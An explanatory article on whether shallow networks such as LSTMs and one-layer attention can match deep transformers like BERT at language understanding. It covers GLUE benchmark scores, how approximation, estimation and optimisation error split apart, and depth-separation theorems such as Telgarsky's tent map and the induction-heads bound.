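# Can a shallow neural network match a deep transformer at understanding language?

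## What the question means and the models it compares

A neural network that processes language turns each word into a list of numbers and passes those numbers through one or more layers. Each layer transforms the numbers in a way the network learns during training, and the network's depth is its number of layers. Until about 2018, many language systems had only one or two layers. The transformers that replaced them, such as Google's BERT, have 12, 24 or more layers and learn from billions of words of ordinary text before they are trained on a particular task. They scored so much higher on tests of language understanding that many researchers came to see shallow networks as obsolete.

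In *Distilling Task-Specific Knowledge from BERT into Simple Neural Networks*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2019) questioned whether a simple architecture "actually lacks representation power for text modeling". Representation power is the set of functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), whether or not training ever finds that setting. A shallow network might score badly because no setting of its weights would work well, or because good settings exist but ordinary training misses them, which is a failure of trainability. A test score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

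### The tasks

Much of the evidence comes from GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine existing sets of English sentences and sentence pairs. Four of the nine matter most here. Unless another source is named, the examples come from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model.

- SST-2 (67,000 training sentences): label a sentence from a film review positive or negative. One positive example praises a director who "artfully bends technical know-how to the service of psychological insight".
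- CoLA (8,500 training examples): label a string of words acceptable or unacceptable as English. "John made Bill master of himself" is acceptable. "Us love they", an example from *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019), is not.
- QQP (364,000 training pairs): decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. "What attributes would have made you highly desirable in ancient Rome?" does not duplicate a question about getting a first job at an IT company.
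- MNLI (393,000 training pairs): decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If a speaker from Saint Louis recalls the Cardinals as "mostly a losing team", that contradicts the hypothesis "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won."

Most GLUE tasks are scored by accuracy. CoLA has far more acceptable than unacceptable sentences, so it uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Scaled by 100, MCC is 0 for uninformed guessing and 100 for perfect labelling. GLUE soon stopped being hard, and by 2019 T5 had nearly matched human performance on its more difficult successor, SuperGLUE. GLUE remains useful for this question because both shallow and deep networks have been tested on it.

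### From a sentence to a label

A model doing the SST-2 task might have to classify the sentence "I loved the comedy". Every model here starts with word embeddings, a table of one learned vector per word, often with 300 numbers per vector in the shallow models. The table turns the sentence into four vectors, x₁ to x₄. Every model ends with a classifier, which in its simplest form multiplies a single sentence vector h by a weight matrix W. The result, z = Wh, holds one raw score, or logit, per label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The models differ in how they compute h from the four word vectors.

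A bag-of-words model averages the word vectors: h = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4. The vector for "loved" pulls the average towards the positive side, which is often enough to get the sentiment right. But "comedy the loved I" has the same average as "I loved the comedy", so the model must give both the same label. Wang and colleagues tested a version that used pretrained word vectors and trained only the classifier. It scored 80.0 on SST-2 and 0.0 on CoLA.

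A recurrent network takes one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that carries information about the words so far. It computes h₁ from "I", then h₂ from "loved" and h₁, and so on to h₄, with the same weights at every step. In principle nothing need get lost: as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, points out, with a powerful enough update function the hidden state could simply store everything seen so far. In practice plain recurrent networks struggle to hold on to early words, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell and three gates to help. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the central step as

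c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · (new content from word t)

where c is the memory cell. The forget gate f and the input gate i are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word, the previous hidden state and the old memory. A forget gate near 1 keeps the old memory and one near 0 erases it; the input gate controls how much of the new word enters. An output gate then controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. At the word "the", a trained network can hold the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, and so carry "loved" forward almost unchanged.

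A BiLSTM runs two of these, one from "I" to "comedy" and the other, with its own weights, from "comedy" back to "I". Tang and colleagues join the last hidden state from each direction and feed the result to a small classifier with one hidden layer. For sentence pairs, their model encodes each sentence separately with the same BiLSTM, giving vectors a and b, and the classifier receives a, b, their elementwise product and their absolute difference. The model can't relate words in the premise to words in the hypothesis while encoding them, which is a real handicap on a task like MNLI.

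An attention layer lets every position draw directly on every other position. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its own vector. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j gives a score, softmax turns the scores into weights a_ij that add up to 1 over j, and the output at position i is the weighted average Σ_j a_ij v_j of the values. The position of "loved" might put most of its weight on "comedy", however far apart the two words are. Attention on its own ignores word order, so designers add a vector for each position to the word embedding. With only one layer, the weights depend only on the raw words and their positions. A second layer can compute its weights from vectors that already combine information from several positions.

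BERT is a stack of such layers, each with a small feed-forward network after the attention step. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT-base, with 12 layers and 110 million weights, and BERT-large, with 24 layers and 340 million. A special marker goes in front of the sentence, every layer updates the vector at every position, and the marker's final vector serves as h. A sentence pair goes in as a single sequence, so the premise and hypothesis can attend to each other from the first layer.

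BERT's training has two stages. In pretraining, the procedure selects 15% of the word pieces in a text, hides most of them, and adjusts the weights so that the network predicts the originals, such as the missing word in "I loved the ___". The network also learns to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The pretraining text was 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. In fine-tuning, Devlin and colleagues added one classification matrix and adjusted all the weights using labelled examples for the task.

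### What counts as depth

Depth is easy to count for most of these models. The bag of words has no layer between embeddings and classifier, a single attention layer has depth one, and BERT has depth 12 or 24. Recurrent networks are harder to classify. *Dive into Deep Learning* warns against confusing hidden layers with hidden states, since a one-layer LSTM has one layer but as many hidden states as there are words. In "I loved the comedy", information about "I" goes through the same layer four times before the sentence ends. Graves and colleagues call recurrent networks "inherently deep in time", as opposed to the depth in space that comes from stacking layers. *How to Construct Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) likewise notes that the usual definition of depth does not apply to them in any simple way.

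*Architectural Complexity Measures of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) separates the two quantities. The longest path from a word to an output n words later has at most n·d_r + d_f steps, where d_r is the recurrent depth (steps added per word) and d_f is the feedforward depth (roughly the ordinary layer count plus one). A one-layer network has d_r = 1 and d_f = 2, so the longest path from "I" to an output at "comedy" has 3 + 2 = 5 steps, and the longest path across a 30-word sentence has 31. Stacking layers adds few steps. According to *Recurrent Highway Networks* (2016), the longest path between hidden states T words apart in a network with d stacked recurrent layers has d + T − 1 steps, so a second layer adds only one.

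A one-layer BiLSTM still counts as shallow by convention, and there is a reason for the convention. Its steps in time all reuse one set of weights, and each step takes in one new word. Each of BERT's layers has weights of its own and works on the whole sentence. (Designers can also apply a single transformer layer many times over, which gives depth without extra weights.)

### Where a shortfall can come from

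Suppose a shallow network makes more errors than the best possible model. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error into three parts:

E = E_app + E_est + E_opt

Approximation error, E_app, is the gap between the best possible function and the best function the network can compute with any weights. Estimation error, E_est, arises because the training sample is finite, so the weights that fit it best are not the ones that would do best on new sentences. Optimisation error, E_opt, arises because the training algorithm does not find the weights that fit the sample best.

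In an invented example, the best possible model mislabels 5% of new review sentences, the best possible one-layer BiLSTM 6%, the BiLSTM that best fits the training set 11%, and the BiLSTM that training actually produces 13%. The trained BiLSTM's error rate is 8 points higher than the best possible model's, made up of 1 point of approximation error, 5 of estimation error and 2 of optimisation error. An experimenter sees only the 13%, but Tang and colleagues' question is about the 1 point of approximation error.

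More labelled data can reduce estimation error and a better training procedure can reduce optimisation error, but neither reduces approximation error. If the same architecture scores higher after a change in its training, then better weights existed all along, but an unchanged score doesn't rule them out. Distillation, in which a shallow student network learns to copy a deep teacher's outputs, is one such change.

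A proof about what a network can represent concerns only the approximation error, E_app. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that analyses of a class of networks often assume perfect optimisation, and that an approximation theorem gives a guarantee for a trained network only when combined with compatible estimates of the other two errors.

Pretraining is a fourth difference between the models, and its effects are easy to mistake for those of depth. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words of other text before it was fine-tuned on SST-2, while the shallow networks usually had only pretrained word vectors. The T5 experiments show how much pretraining matters by comparing the same deep transformer with and without it.

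| Model | Pretraining | CoLA (MCC) | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | word vectors only | 0.0 | 80.0 | 79.1 | 56.0 |
| Two-layer BiLSTM | word vectors only | 15.7 | 85.9 | 81.7 | 70.3 |
| T5 transformer | none | 12.3 | 80.6 | 86.6 | 68.0 |
| T5 transformer | full | 53.8 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | full | 52.1 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 84.6 |

The first two rows are Wang and colleagues' baselines. The T5 scores come from validation data and the others from test data, so small differences mean little, especially on QQP, where the test set has a different mix of labels from the training set. Even so, without pretraining the deep transformer did no better than the BiLSTM on three of the four tasks. Both T5 rows use the same architecture, which can compute the same functions with or without pretraining, so none of the 41-point gap between them on CoLA is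 approximation error.

Deeper models still score higher when pretraining is equal. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERTs of different sizes by the same procedure. At the same width, accuracy on MNLI was 77.9% with 3 layers, 81.9% with 6 and 84.4% with 12. The deeper models also had more weights, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of depth either.

### What it would mean to match

The least demanding sense of "match" is equal accuracy on one task. Two models that each get 84% of MNLI right could still disagree on as many as 32% of the examples, if their mistakes never coincided. Real models disagree less than that. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports on 100 copies of BERT-base, all fine-tuned on MNLI from the same pretrained weights. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

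In a much stricter sense, matching means that the shallow network gives the same output as the deep one on every input. Researchers who train a student network to copy a teacher network call the degree of agreement fidelity. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often predict quite differently from their teachers even when they have the capacity for a perfect match. The clearest case is self-distillation, where student and teacher share an architecture. The student would match perfectly if it had the teacher's weights, but training still fails to produce a perfect match.

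It is less clear whether the disagreement lowers accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong link between fidelity and the benefit of distillation on small datasets, although fidelity never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested language models on mathematical and commonsense reasoning and found only a weak link. An experiment that reports only accuracy does not show that two networks compute the same thing.

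"Match" can also mean having the same general ability across tasks, which Wang and colleagues built GLUE to reward. They included tasks with little training data so that a model would have to carry knowledge over from one task to another. BERT does this by starting from the same pretrained weights for eleven tasks. A BiLSTM trained only for sentiment might equal BERT on SST-2 but be useless for other tasks.

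Even within a single task, a good score doesn't always indicate wider ability. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) fine-tuned BERTs of several sizes on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of inference problems designed so that shortcuts such as counting shared words give the wrong answer. Guessing scores 50% on HANS. A BERT with 42 million weights got 80% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, while BERT-large got about 86% and between 72% and 78%. The training set-up also affected HANS scores. BERT-base scored 84% on MNLI under both set-ups in the study, but averaged 54% on HANS under one and 69% under the other.

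## Theorems about one-hidden-layer and recurrent networks

Approximation error is the part of a network's shortfall that better training cannot remove, and mathematicians can study it without training any network. Some theorems show that a large enough network can compute a given function, while others, called lower bounds, show that no network below a certain size can. Most lower bounds are worst-case results. They apply to one function constructed to be hard, or to networks that must answer correctly on every possible input, and they may not hold in easier cases.

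### Universal approximation

The simplest shallow network has one hidden layer of m units, and m is its width. Each unit multiplies the input numbers by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed curve σ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the units:

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m)

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that one-hidden-layer networks can approximate any continuous function f of d numbers between 0 and 1. If the activation σ is continuous and tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞, then for every ε > 0 some width m and choice of weights give a network output F(x) with |F(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε at every x. In 1991 Kurt Hornik extended the result to every activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, also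 give the final version, proved by Leshno and colleagues in 1993, that a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial. The ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z), a standard choice in modern networks, therefore works.

The theorem covers every continuous function and every input, and it rests on no unproved assumption. A sentence of up to 30 words from a fixed vocabulary can be padded with blanks to 30 words and represented by laying its word vectors end to end. At 300 numbers per word, this gives a list of 9,000 numbers, which can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. There are finitely many such sentences, so some continuous function matches BERT's logits on all of them. A network with one hidden layer can approximate that function as closely as desired, so with no limit on width, a shallow network has the representation power to copy BERT on these sentences.

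Extra width does not rescue a bag-of-words model, because the average word vector that reaches its classifier has already lost the word order.

The theorem puts no limit on the width m, and Cybenko's proof gives no value for it. The proof runs by contradiction. If some continuous function could not be approximated, a certain non-zero weighting of the points in the cube would give zero total weight to every region on one side of a flat cut, but only the zero weighting does that. Constructive proofs do give a width, and it can be very large. For a function of one number whose slope never exceeds C, Mukherjee and Talukdar build a staircase from C/ε units, so a slope of 10 and an error of 0.01 take 1,000 units. A similar construction for d numbers, which uses two hidden layers, divides the input space into cells of side δ and needs about (1/δ)^d units. For a single word vector of 300 numbers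 and cells of side 0.1, that is 10^300 units. This count is for one construction, and better-designed networks may need far fewer.

Andrew Barron found a better rate in 1993. If the inputs lie within distance r of the origin, a network with about m units can achieve an average squared error of at most 4r²B²/m, where B is larger for functions that vary more rapidly. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, but B can be very large. The theorem gives no value of B for any language task.

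Universal approximation also doesn't limit the amount of training data needed. A network can fit a training set with few units. Mukherjee and Talukdar cite a 1988 result by Baum that one hidden layer of N/d on-off units, rounded up, can split N points in d dimensions into any two classes, as long as the points don't line up in special ways. If each of the 67,000 training sentences in SST-2 became a vector of 300 numbers, 224 units could reproduce every training label. They could do the same if the labels were shuffled at random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the network will label new sentences correctly. Proving that good weights exist also doesn't provide a way to find them.

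### Depth and the tent map

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, measured how much width a shallow network needs to make up for missing depth, using one carefully chosen function. Its building block is the tent map, which on the interval from 0 to 1 takes two ReLU units:

h(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 1/2)

The graph of h rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, h(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so h(h(x)) rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The same happens as x goes from 1/2 to 1, so h(h(x)) has four straight pieces. Each further application of h doubles the number of pieces, so k applications give 2^k. A network with k hidden layers of two units each computes this function.

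A network with one hidden layer has to build the same graph by adding the weighted outputs of its units. Each ReLU unit contributes a line with a single kink, so m units give at most m kinks and m + 1 straight pieces. The layer therefore needs at least 2^k − 1 units to produce 2^k pieces.

| Applications of the tent map | Units in the deep network | Least units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
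| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

A small shallow network can make large errors even when it only has to approximate the function. The ten-fold tent map alternates between 0 and 1 at the 1,025 points 0, 1/1024, 2/1024, ..., 1. Telgarsky's counting argument implies that the output of a network with a single hidden layer of 254 units is on the wrong side of 1/2 for at least a quarter of those points.

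His main theorem is more general. For every k, there is a function that a ReLU network can compute with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units, while every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units has an average error of at least 1/64. For k = 10, the deep network has 2,008 layers and the shallow ones have at most 10. A later version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) needs only about k² layers for the deep network. These results don't depend on unproved assumptions, but they are worst-case results about one constructed function.

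The tent map separates deep networks from a single feed-forward layer, but not from a single recurrent layer. Every layer of the deep network uses the same weights, so a recurrent network with two ReLU units can compute the k-fold tent map by reading x and then running for a total of k steps, with each step acting as one layer.

Until 2026, the known exponential gaps between two fixed depths all concerned one hidden layer against two, starting with a result by Eldan and Shamir. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved such a gap at every depth. For any number j of hidden layers, there is a function of d inputs, with values between 0 and 1, that a network with j + 1 hidden layers can compute with a width of order d⁴. On the same function, any network with j hidden layers and width up to 2^d/(2dj) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With 30 inputs, a network with one hidden layer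 would need a width of more than about 18 million to get below that error. The theorem does not depend on any unproven assumption, but both the function and the distribution of inputs are specially constructed, and all the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Rescaling them to a normal size would make the function exponentially steep.

### Does language contain such functions?

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes Telgarsky's separation as a result only about approximation that depends on extreme oscillations. The equivalent in a sentence classifier would be a label that flips a thousand times as the input moves steadily in one direction.

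Negation is the most obvious way to flip a label repeatedly in language, since each added "it is false that" reverses the meaning. But the label then depends only on the number of negations, so one hidden layer can count them and compute a zigzag function of the count, using about one ReLU unit per negation. Ten negations need about ten units rather than 1,023, and few people write sentences with more than two negations.

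The better argument for depth is that language is hierarchical, with words forming phrases and phrases forming clauses. Mukherjee and Talukdar suggest that deep networks mirror this structure layer by layer, while a shallow network must flatten it into one transformation. Researchers study how deep networks learn such structure using random hierarchy models, which are artificial data from a special class of grammars. The argument from hierarchy is a reasonable intuition, but the tent-map theorem does not prove a lower bound for any language task.

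However, Safran cites a theorem by Hsu and colleagues that covers functions whose output changes at a bounded rate, with inputs uniformly distributed over a cube. One hidden layer can approximate any such function to any fixed accuracy, with a width that grows only polynomially in the number of inputs.

Strong separations for well-behaved functions are very hard to prove, so the lack of them is not evidence that none exist. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a proof that networks of depth 6 or more cannot approximate some well-behaved function would also prove a lower bound for threshold circuits of depth 4 or more. Threshold circuits are networks of simple on-off gates. Most known techniques cannot prove such a bound if pseudorandom functions exist, which is a standard but unproved assumption in cryptography.

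### Recurrent networks and precision

In the early 1990s Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture, but it requires conditions that no real network meets. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) points out that the simulated machine reads the whole input and then computes for any number of steps, whereas a language model or classifier normally takes one step per word. The construction also stores an unlimited memory in a single number. To add a 0 to the memory, it replaces the stored number g with g/4 + 1/4, so starting from 0, the number becomes 0.25, then 0.3125, then 0.328125. Each entry needs finer resolution than the last, and a 32-bit number runs out of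 precision after roughly 15 entries.

With finite precision, a recurrent network has a finite number of possible states. Weiss and colleagues showed that the choice of architecture still matters, because only some architectures can count. Their test case is the language aⁿbⁿ, strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An LSTM can recognise it with one memory cell. It holds the forget and input gates at 1 and sets the new content to +1 for each a and −1 for each b. On "aaabbb" the cell goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the final 0 shows that the numbers of a's and b's are equal.

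The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, cannot count the way an LSTM can. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a value between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. An LSTM's counter is limited too, since a 32-bit floating-point number can count up in ones only to about 16.8 million, but no sentence is close to that long.

The difference also appeared when Weiss and colleagues trained one-layer networks with 10 units on strings with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256, while the GRU began to accept strings with one b too many at n = 39, inside its training range. On random test strings with n up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. The LSTM's counting was still imperfect, because it might add 0.99 for an a and subtract 0.98 for a b, and these small errors accumulated.

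Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, ranked recurrent networks by how many different states they can reach as the input gets longer. They included the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), whose gates depend on the last few words but not on the hidden state. They also tested a harder language, aⁿbⁿ followed by any string of a's and b's.

| One-layer network | Reachable states after n symbols | aⁿbⁿ | aⁿbⁿ, then anything |
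|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network, GRU | fixed number | no | no |
| QRNN | grows as a power of n | only with a two-layer classifier | no, with any classifier |
| LSTM | grows as a power of n | yes | yes |

The QRNN can keep a running count, but it cannot react when the count reaches zero, so later symbols erase the record of a match. A second QRNN layer fixes this (apart from a technicality about the empty string), so depth clearly adds power to this recurrent network. The LSTM needs only one layer. Merrill and colleagues proved these results for saturated networks, in which every gate is fully open or fully closed. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that ordinary trained networks follow the same hierarchy.

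It is unclear how much language understanding depends on counting. Weiss and colleagues suggest that counting helps when a network reads parse trees written with brackets, and they note that earlier work on that task used LSTMs, not GRUs. Ordinary English sentences rarely nest more than a few levels deep, and a fixed number of states is enough to track nesting that shallow.

### How much fits in the hidden state

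A recurrent network's memory at any point in a sentence is limited to what it passes from one step to the next. In a bidirectional LSTM with 150 units per direction, each direction passes on 150 numbers in the hidden state and 150 in the memory cell. At 32 bits per number, those 300 numbers hold 9,600 bits. A word from a vocabulary of 65,536 (2¹⁶) takes 16 bits, so the state could in principle store 600 words, or 150 words at 8 bits per number.

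That is an upper limit, and a real LSTM cannot use every bit so efficiently. The saturated networks in the hierarchy give a stricter upper limit. After 30 words, a cell that counts up or down by one at each word holds one of 61 values, which is a little under 6 bits. The 150 cells together hold at most about 890 bits, and 30 words take up 480. Under either limit, a modest LSTM has room for a whole sentence, so storage is not what limits it on single sentences.

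The ceiling does matter for long inputs. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, studied position lookup, in which the model reads N symbols and then a position, such as 17, and must output the 17th symbol. In their proof, Alice runs the recurrent network over the N symbols and sends Bob only the hidden state. Bob can feed in any position and read off the symbol there, so the hidden state must contain the entire sequence. A network with m units at b bits each therefore needs m·b ≥ N, even if the symbols are only 0s and 1s. With 128 units at 64 bits, the limit is about 8,000 symbols.

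The bound applies to any recurrent update rule, including the LSTM's, and to any number of layers if m counts the units in all of them. Its proof relies on no unproved assumptions. It is a worst-case bound, since the network must answer correctly for every sequence and every position.

### Recurrence against one attention layer

One attention layer can do position lookup at a width that grows only with the logarithm of N. Bhattamishra and colleagues give each position a code vector, chosen so that the match between a code and itself is at least 3/4 and the match between two different codes is at most 1/4. About log N dimensions are enough for N such codes. The query is the code for the requested position, scaled up by a factor η, so the attention weight on the right symbol is at least

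1/(1 + N·e^(−η/2))

This reaches 3/4 when η = 2 ln(3N), which is about 14 for 400 symbols and 20 for 8,000. A feed-forward step then recovers the symbol from the weighted average. The layer succeeds because it keeps all N vectors available, whereas the recurrent network must compress them into one state.

The advantage reverses for recognising nested brackets. A recurrent network of fixed size can recognise strings of any length with two types of bracket nested at most two deep, such as "([])()", since it only has to remember the brackets currently open. One attention layer of fixed size cannot, because its width times its number of attention heads must be at least (N − 1)/(3(b + log N)), where b is again the number of bits per number. This result is also worst-case and unconditional.

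Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained models on both tasks, with sequences of 20 to 400 symbols. On position lookup, a one-layer transformer of width 64 became almost perfect within a few thousand training steps. Five kinds of recurrent model, with up to six layers and 256 units, did worse beyond length 100, even with ten times as much training. On brackets, a one-layer transformer of width 256 was almost perfect up to length 100 but did worse on longer sequences, while an LSTM with 64 units stayed almost perfect up to length 400.

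These results agree with the theorems in direction, but the theorems do not explain them. The lookup task used 64 different symbols, or 6 bits each, so 256 units at 32 bits can store about 1,365 symbols, well above the lengths at which the recurrent models failed. The bracket bound is even weaker, since for a single attention head of width 256 at 32 bits it rules out nothing below about 30,000 symbols. The failures at a few hundred symbols must come from training or from limits that these proofs do not capture.

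Some separations depend on unproved assumptions. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can compute only what certain circuits of fixed depth can. If those circuits are as weak as most complexity theorists believe, some state-tracking tasks can be done by a recurrent network on inputs of every length but not by a fixed-depth transformer. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why circuits are a suitable model for transformers, which process all positions in parallel, and automata for recurrent networks, which update a state one symbol at a time. Several of the limits on one attention layer do not apply to two.

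### Adding layers to a recurrent network

*On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel et al., 2026) studies what extra layers add to recurrent networks, starting with linear ones, which have no activation function. Unlike a stack of linear feed-forward layers, a stack of linear recurrent layers is not equivalent to a single layer. A network with L layers of n units can copy a number from p steps earlier only if p is at most L(n − 1), so at a fixed width each added layer makes new functions possible.

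The gain comes from the extra units as much as from the depth. One layer with nL units is more powerful than L layers of n units, but it has more weights. To copy from 196 steps back, four layers of 50 units use 17,750 weights, while a single layer needs 197 units and 39,203 weights. Depth therefore saves about half the weights, a much smaller saving than for the tent map, where a deep network uses 20 units and a shallow one needs 1,023. The authors proved these unconditional, worst-case theorems only for linear networks, but they argue that the saving should carry over to others.

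Where a recurrent network applies its activation function can matter more than its depth. Many recent state-space models, which are a type of recurrent network, keep the step from one word to the next linear and apply nonlinear functions only between layers. Lizaire and colleagues proved that no fixed number of such layers can do everything that one layer can when it multiplies its input with its hidden state. An example is parity, the task of deciding at each step whether the number of −1s so far is even or odd. On sequences of length 20, networks with nonlinearity only between layers failed with one or two layers and needed four or more, while networks with nonlinearity in the recurrent step learned the task with one layer and fewer than 20 units. An LSTM's gates multiply its state by functions of the input, so the theorem does not show that a one-layer LSTM has this limitation.

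Lizaire and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks to predict the next character in a 40,000-line Shakespeare collection. Deeper networks did better at almost every parameter count. In networks that multiply input and state, two layers did somewhat better than one, but four did no better than two. Because these results come from training, they do not show whether the shallower networks were unable to represent a better predictor or training failed to find one.

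## Theorems about one attention layer against several

Unlike a recurrent network, an attention layer keeps every word's vector available, so memory is not its main limit. But a single layer compares words only once, so it cannot base one lookup on the result of another.

### What one layer can memorise

One attention layer can still tell apart any finite set of sentences. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023), in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, proved that a single attention head followed by a feed-forward network can reproduce any labelling of such a set, as long as each position has its own vector and the feed-forward network is large enough. The head gives every sentence a different fingerprint, and the feed-forward network maps fingerprints to labels. In the proof, each word becomes a single number a_i, and the head computes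 the softmax average

Σ a_i·e^(a_i) / Σ e^(a_i)

A text with the numbers 0 and 10 gets 9.99955, and a text with 5 and 10 gets 9.96654. The larger number mostly determines the result, but the smaller one changes the decimals. A head that attended only to its highest-scoring word would return 10 for both texts. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that no single layer of such heads can produce the fingerprints.

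The fingerprints may lie extremely close together. With a vocabulary of ten words, the minimum gap that the proof guarantees is below 10^−6,000, whereas the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10^−45. The feed-forward network is also large, with about 2dnN weights for N sentences of n words and d numbers per word vector. For the 67,000 training sentences of SST-2, at 30 words each and 300 numbers per word, it would need 1.2 billion weights, about eleven times as many as BERT-base has. A deeper feed-forward network could use far fewer weights. Adding another feed-forward network before the attention layer makes the model a universal approximator, so depth is unnecessary if size is unlimited, as with networks that have one hidden layer.

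Kajitsuka and Sato also trained simplified transformers on CoNLL-2003, a dataset that labels each word. A one-layer model reached 98.7% training accuracy after 800 passes through the data, and models with three and six layers learned much faster. The researchers conjecture that the advantage of depth on such tasks is faster learning. These training accuracies measure only memorisation.

### Skip-trigrams

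In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out what one attention layer does in a language model, which predicts the next word from the words before it. Without the feed-forward networks, which they removed to simplify the analysis, the model is a sum of lookup tables. One table holds bigrams, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each attention head adds a set of skip-trigrams, patterns made of an earlier word, the current word and the next word. In "keep … in mind", a head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind".

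A head stores its skip-trigrams in two tables. One gives the attention score for each pair of current word and earlier word, and the other gives the effect of each earlier word on the probability of each possible next word. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but neither covers all three words. So a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained models.

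The table description is slightly too simple, because a head's attention weights add up to 1. When a head attends more to one word it attends less to the others, and this competition lets it respond to combinations. Suppose that the only possible texts are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model must predict the letter after Q. Any single earlier letter leaves T and F equally likely, so skip-trigrams are useless. Two heads in one layer can solve the problem:

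- One head attends to B if B is present, and this has no effect on the output. Otherwise it attends to C, which raises T, or to D, which raises F.
- The other head attends to A if A is present, again with no effect. Otherwise it attends to C, which raises F, or to D, which raises T.

So one layer can do more than look up skip-trigrams.

### The induction task

Text often repeats itself. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current word is A, then B is a good guess for the next word. The induction task is to find that B. Two attention layers can solve it for the sequence C A B D A as follows.

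| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | B | D | A |
| Tag from layer one (the preceding token) | none | C | A | B | D |
| Does the tag match the current token, A? | no | no | yes | no | no |

In layer one, each position attends to the position before it and copies that token as a tag. In layer two, position 5 attends to position 3, which has the tag A, and copies the token there, which is B.

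In a single layer, the vector at position 3 contains only "B" and "3", with no tag showing that an A came before it. A head at position 5 can find the earlier A at position 2, but it retrieves only "A" and "2" and would need another lookup to read position 3. A single layer can still complete familiar pairs. If "Barack Obama" appeared earlier, a head at a later "Barack" can attend to "Obama" because the weights already link the two names. This does not work for two invented names that never appeared together in training. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied earlier words to places where they were plausible. They found heads that perform the general lookup, which they named induction heads, only in models with at least two attention layers.

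Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that one layer needs to be very large to solve the task exactly. If it has h heads, m numbers per vector and p bits per number, and it answers correctly on every sequence of n symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, then

h·m·p ≥ (n − 1)/(2C)

for some constant C. Two layers need only one head each, a fixed width and a number of bits that grows with log n, which is exponentially smaller.

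The proof is another message-passing argument. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. They build a sequence by putting one of Bob's symbols before each of Alice's bits. Bob's symbol is a question mark before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice has 101 and Bob wants the middle bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. A model that solves the induction task must output the symbol that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

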